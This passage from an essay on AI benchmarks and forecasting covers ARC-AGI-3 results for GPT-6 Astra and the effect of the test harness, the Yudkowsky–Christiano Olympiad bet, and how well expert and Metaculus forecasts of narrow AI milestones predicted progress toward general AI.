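Another fallacy Mitchell describes is the "wishful mnemonic", a term the AI researcher Drew McDermott introduced in 1976 for naming software after the ability its developers hope it has. Benchmark names have the same problem. A program that scores above people on a test called "reading comprehension" may not comprehend much of what it reads. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the puzzles now called ARC-AGI were originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Having "AGI" in the name can make a high score sound like evidence of more than skill at puzzles.

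### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released the third version of the test on 25 March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical paper, describes 135 puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. In keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, the score depends on how many actions the player needs:

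level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly typical successful human took on the level, and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the first of five levels and then failed would score 6.7% overall. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, mainly because it failed to finish almost any levels rather than because it played inefficiently.

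ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. An average person might well get stuck on some games.

GPT-6 Astra's results came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense the history when it gets long.

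| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many news stories, including an earlier one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

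The harness clearly matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain everything. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retained reasoning and condensed history on earlier models. If those settings tripled Sol's 7.8%, it would have scored about 23%, still far below Astra. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%. ARC Prize's results suggest a harmless reason, since Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning and 99.9% one or two settings lower. OpenAI openly states that it publishes the best score at any setting, a rule that favors its models.

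At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes a post by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, saying that "AGI has arrived". But according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Huang had already been telling people this in the spring, when no leading model could score 1% on these games, so his verdict evidently doesn't depend on the games.

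### What ARC Prize had said before

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". If that is true, ARC Prize didn't change its standard after the result.

The record mostly supports this claim, though less clearly than ARC Prize suggests. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk in the spring that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not mean we have AGI, but that while it remained unsolved we could be confident we don't. ARC Prize (2025) had already announced in January 2025 that future versions would keep narrowing the gap between humans and AI. The technical paper calls that gap "definitionally a moving target" and says new versions will be necessary as AI improves.

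Neither the paper nor the launch post, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), warns that a perfect score would prove nothing, although somebody may have said so at the launch event. ARC Prize's pre-launch page, *ARC-AGI-3*, though, called the test the first to measure human-like intelligence in AI and said that we can declare AGI when a system learns as efficiently as humans. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its data on human players as the "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. Someone who read only those two pages could fairly have expected ARC Prize to announce AGI once a model learned the games as efficiently as people do. By ARC Prize's count, Astra at maximum reasoning with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

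The statements are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and puzzle games are only one kind of skill. An AGI would have to pass the test, but a system could pass without being an AGI. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the claim that we lack AGI falsifiable because it rested on problems that humans could solve and AI couldn't. Now that AI can solve these problems, ARC Prize needs others to support the same claim.

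Passing a test that can only rule AGI out is still some evidence of AGI. The strength of that evidence depends on q, the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass. People at ARC Prize seem to have thought q was low. Donkers guessed that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate the games, and that a big laboratory wouldn't do it with money and computing power. ARC Prize as a whole had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Both expectations proved wrong within months. The people who held them should therefore either think AGI is closer than they did in March or admit that the games required less general ability than they believed. ARC Prize has moved partly towards the first view, calling Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

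When ARC Prize did change its rules, it made them easier to satisfy, which suggests it was not trying to keep machines from ever passing. The paper had promised that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, on the grounds that a future AGI wouldn't need one. Kamradt's rule in the spring was slightly different. He would accept anything a company built into its public service for general use, but not help designed for these games. OpenAI says its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so the 99.9% arguably counts under Kamradt's rule but not under the paper's. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. TBPN Digest (2026) also reported a limit of $10,000 per test run at the launch, and every one of Astra's runs cost more than that.

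### Did related abilities arrive?

How Astra succeeded counts in its favour. ARC Prize's replays show it working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, then recording them in its own compact notation, which listed objects, controls and the next few moves. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs to simulate each game and plan a route through it. This is much closer to the ability the test was meant to measure than Deep Blue's search through millions of positions was to Kasparov's thinking.

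There is also less reason than before to suspect that the model had practised on similar puzzles, because ARC Prize deliberately made the third version's hidden games unlike the public ones. ARC Prize believes models had practised on puzzles similar to those in the first two versions. While solving ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, though nobody had given it those numbers. For the third version, developers could still have trained their models on thousands of puzzle games they made themselves, and outsiders have no good way to check.

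If Astra had become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, it should also have improved sharply elsewhere. OpenAI's own figures are mixed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding details in very long documents | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Business tasks across several programs (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Genetics problems (GeneBench Pro) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
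| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The large gain on business tasks is the most relevant, because such work also involves exploring an environment and planning many steps. The last row, which combines many tests run by an outside company, hardly changed and gives Astra's admirers the least support. Live Science reports that the same company found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents, although OpenAI's own test of long documents showed a big improvement. But most of the tests in such an index reward knowledge and practised skills, so a model could get much better at learning new games without scoring higher. Astra's work in real jobs gives less support to the claim of general intelligence, because managers at Epoch AI would have rejected or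 returned everything it produced.

Matching people's efficiency also means matching their cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest near-perfect run cost $17,332 for 55 games, about $315 per game. That gap could close quickly if prices fall, and it has no bearing on whether Astra understood the games.

Astra's success is harder to dismiss than Deep Blue's because Astra used a more general method and some related abilities also improved. But the improvement was patchy, and ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. If it publishes in advance which other abilities it would expect in a system that passes, there should be less argument over what the next perfect score means.

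## Forecasts that relied on narrow milestones

Some of the dates people predicted for AI's narrow successes have passed, so we can check how those forecasts turned out. Nobody can yet score forecasts of general AI, because it hasn't arrived. If the forecasters who did well on narrow milestones also understand general AI better, a milestone such as a gold medal in mathematics is useful evidence about takeoff. But doing well might only show that they understood mathematics competitions. We can also check whether the results gave people good reason to change their minds about general AI.

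### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had replaced Robin Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual progress. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought this was likely, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff as about a third.

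Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo the kind of jump that would be surprising if Christiano's view were right. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone, or roughly 200 Elo points, a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was close to the trend. But DeepMind kept improving it, and Christiano estimated that its strongest successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five. After subtracting a few years for extra hardware and because self-play exaggerates ratings, he concluded that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule, up from his first guess of five.

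Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen a measure in hindsight that made the history look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph he was using predated AlphaGo. A forecast from the time also suggests that the trend was real and that DeepMind exceeded it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie less than three years later.

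The first AlphaGo was roughly on trend, and the programs that followed were far ahead of it. Christiano thought this happened because hardly anyone had been investing in Go, which left a lot of easy progress for the first big company that tried. He expected far fewer such jumps in a crowded industry, but granted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did. Whether AlphaGo matters for general AI therefore depends on whether AI research is as neglected when machines take it over as Go was in 2014. AI research clearly isn't neglected now, which favours Christiano's view.

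Yudkowsky also used a form of the missing-gear argument, which doesn't depend on neglect. His examples were a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations but is almost worthless, and chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have none of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, while companies will push AI towards usefulness at every stage and so find the useful intermediate versions. This seems a good reply to the chimpanzee example, though it doesn't rule out a threshold that companies can't foresee.

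### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano then had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed about. According to Astral Codex Ten, both expected steady progress for years, but Yudkowsky expected it to end abruptly in disaster. Christiano offered to bet on rapid economic growth before the end of the world, but the bet would have paid Yudkowsky only when the end was already close.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as the subject of their forecasts. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano published the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

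| Event, at any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches the gold standard | 8% | At least 16%, later treated as exactly 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |
| An AI reaches bronze or silver but not gold | Perhaps 20% | No figure |

Yudkowsky's forecast required the AI to exist before the contest and keep to the human time limits. An existing challenge for AI at the Olympiad also required developers to publish their system beforehand, but Yudkowsky forecast only that the technical capability would exist.

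They staked credibility instead of money. The more accurate forecaster would gain

credit = log₂(winner's probability / loser's probability)

measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure would have told an observer very little about which of them to trust.

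At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal languages for them, and the computation took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini language model worked from the original English text and finished within the 4.5 hours allowed each day. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's coordinators graded the answers, though they didn't examine the system that produced them.

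OpenAI had announced the same score, with the same five problems solved, a few days earlier. It had arranged for three former medallists to grade its answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that results depend heavily on how much time and help a contestant gets, and on how many attempts. He declined to comment on any result whose method the developer hadn't disclosed beforehand. His caution applies more to OpenAI's result than to Google's, and Google's was enough to decide the bet.

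A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A reader commented under Christiano's post that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem did better, but only narrowly. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But under a rule Christiano had set in advance, the "hardest" problem was problem 6 unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. It had also exceeded the time limit. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, and neither company's model solved it.

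### One bit of evidence

The gold medal was partly due to luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale goes up to 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. If one of the medium problems had been hard, the same models might have missed gold, although the threshold would probably have been lower too. Epoch AI does credit them with a gain in reliability, since each had to produce five complete proofs with one submission per problem.

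It is also unclear how much a forecast about the Olympiad reflects a view of takeoff. Christiano said his forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. One reader of the post, who stated no view of takeoff, gave gold a 30% chance on intuition alone and, by the bet's formula, scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky.

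One bit of evidence, taken at face value, doubles the odds. Someone who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Another commenter proposed a factor of 1.05 instead, which would give Yudkowsky 51%. Christiano largely accepted the objection, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

But Christiano had also said that gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, so he must have thought gold more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does.

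How the win came about weakens that reason. AI went from silver to gold in a year, and two companies reached the same score within days of each other, both using language models. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that it reached gold without a narrow, task-specific method. This looks more like the crowded industry Christiano described than like a lone team finding a trick. Gold came earlier than Christiano expected, which favours Yudkowsky, but the fairly gradual progress towards it fits Christiano's view better. For judging takeoff, that gradual progress should probably count at least as much as the early date.

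### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* For each of 32 milestones, researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it. The survey as a whole received 352 responses, a much larger sample than Hanson's.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
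|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018 and reached the top league in 2019, but with game data instead of video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | About 2022 | In 2024 the best robots could fold clothes but were still much slower |
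| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | About 2026 | ChatGPT could write passable ones by late 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90 |

Experts' forecast of 2050 for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, was about 25 years too late. DeepSeek graded its own result on an exam that had been public for almost a year, but even if a strict judge rejected that result, the Olympiad results make 2050 look far too late. The forecasts for poker and essays were a few years late at most, and those for laundry were too early.

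The StarCraft forecast is harder to score. By the usual account, AI met the milestone three or four years earlier than forecast, but AlphaStar never showed that it could beat the very best players half the time using only what a person sees on the screen. After 2019, DeepMind had little reason to keep working toward that exact condition. Forecasters can be wrong about whether anyone will try to meet a condition, as well as about the date.

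The same researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. When Grace and colleagues instead asked them when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they answered about 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year difference suggests that most respondents had no firm view of the general date. They seem to have been less confused about narrow tasks, but their forecast for the Putnam competition was still off by a quarter of a century.

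Other forecasts of mathematical skill were also too low. In 2021 Alexander Wei, a doctoral student who later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes him recalling that he thought everyone else was too optimistic. The paid forecasters in the same exercise expected about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022.

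In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to win Olympiad gold by 2025. *Superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, gave it a 2.3% chance. Experts gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. By then experts had seen the Olympiad result and the steep rise in scores on tests such as FrontierMath, so they appear to have corrected too little.

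This is good evidence of a bias, but only for forecasts about benchmarks. A test that attracts forecasters usually has a clear score and attracts developers too. The laundry forecast suggests that the bias may disappear or reverse for physical work.

### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and it defines generality by a list of narrow tests. A single system has to pass all four:

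- A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, held entirely in text.
- *Winograd schemas*, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. The system has to score at least 90% on a demanding set.
- *The mathematics section of the SAT*, the American college entrance exam. The system has to read images of the pages and beat 75% of students, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
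- *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game. The system has to learn from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. Four specialist programs joined together would not qualify.

Requiring one system to pass all four tests applies the minimum rule again, because its chance of passing them all by a given date can't exceed its chance of passing the hardest one. If the chances are 99% on three tests and 50% on the fourth, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is about 49%. Further progress on the first three would barely change the forecast.

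Between August 2025 and late July 2026, the community's median date moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, while AI improved rapidly on nearly every popular benchmark. Over the same period, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for automated coding earlier.

Some of the delay is to be expected when a question stays open. Suppose forecasters think the event has the same chance of happening every month. A median wait of 20 months in August 2025 would still be 20 months in July 2026, moving the median date from April 2027 to March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months of delay without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. The assumption is crude, and forecasters who expected AI to improve steadily should have expected the wait to shrink.

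The wording probably explains much of the rest. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a well-known set of Winograd schemas and did better than about 89% of students on SAT mathematics, so a lack of skill at those two tests is hardly the obstacle. But a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, which disqualifies it under a strict reading of the rule, however good it is at mathematics. The Loebner contest hasn't run for years. The 100 hours of play allowed for Montezuma's Revenge amount to 21.6 million frames, and Agent57 needed up to about 230 times as many to reach the human baseline on most Atari games.

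A language model that has read guides to the game might learn it much faster than Agent57, but somebody has to run the test and publish the result, and no company earns anything from exploring all 24 rooms. Forecasters who noticed this during the year had good reason to move their dates later, even if they also thought general AI was getting closer. Some may have become more doubtful about AI, but it's impossible to tell from the median how many. The median may also have moved because different people were answering, so a later date on this question is poor evidence that general AI is further off.

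### Does missing the narrow date mean missing the general one?

Adjusting the experts' general forecast in proportion to their error on one milestone gives very different dates depending on the milestone. The 2016 experts expected the Putnam to take 34 years and human-level AI to take 45. The Putnam took about nine, and if human-level AI arrives proportionally early, it will take 12 years and come in 2028. But by the end of 2024, laundry folding had already taken 50% longer than they expected, and the same correction based on laundry moves human-level AI to 2084 or later.

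Forecast errors seem to be correlated among similar tasks. Forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad and the Putnam were all too late, so anyone who saw the MATH forecast fail in 2022 had good reason to expect the other two milestones sooner. The correlation between mathematics and robotics looks much weaker. The 2016 definition of human-level AI included every task, including physical ones, so its date depends on whichever skill AI masters last. The experts' mistake about mathematics may not help much in predicting when that will happen.

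Experts' revisions to their forecasts show only a loose connection between narrow milestones and expectations for general AI. In a 2022 survey, the median date for human-level AI was about 2060, almost the same as in 2016, although AI had passed several milestones earlier than expected between the two surveys. In the next survey, a year after ChatGPT's release, the median was 2047. Researchers apparently didn't consider StarCraft or poker strong evidence about general AI, and changed their minds when they saw one system do many things. That is a reasonable way to treat narrow milestones, but they may also have been reacting to publicity.

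The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament and found no clear relationship between their accuracy on questions that resolved by 2025 and how much long-term danger they expected from AI. Danger isn't the same as speed, and few questions had resolved, but a comparison like this would have revealed a strong link between short-term skill and long-term views.

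Even a reliable correction to the date of human-level AI wouldn't settle how fast takeoff will be. A forecaster could predict human-level AI 20 years too late and still be right that AI will need another five years to go far beyond it. One commenter on the Olympiad bet noted that people had come to treat late arrival and smooth takeoff as a single view, apparently because Christiano held both. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and nothing about the way the models won undermines that part of his forecast.
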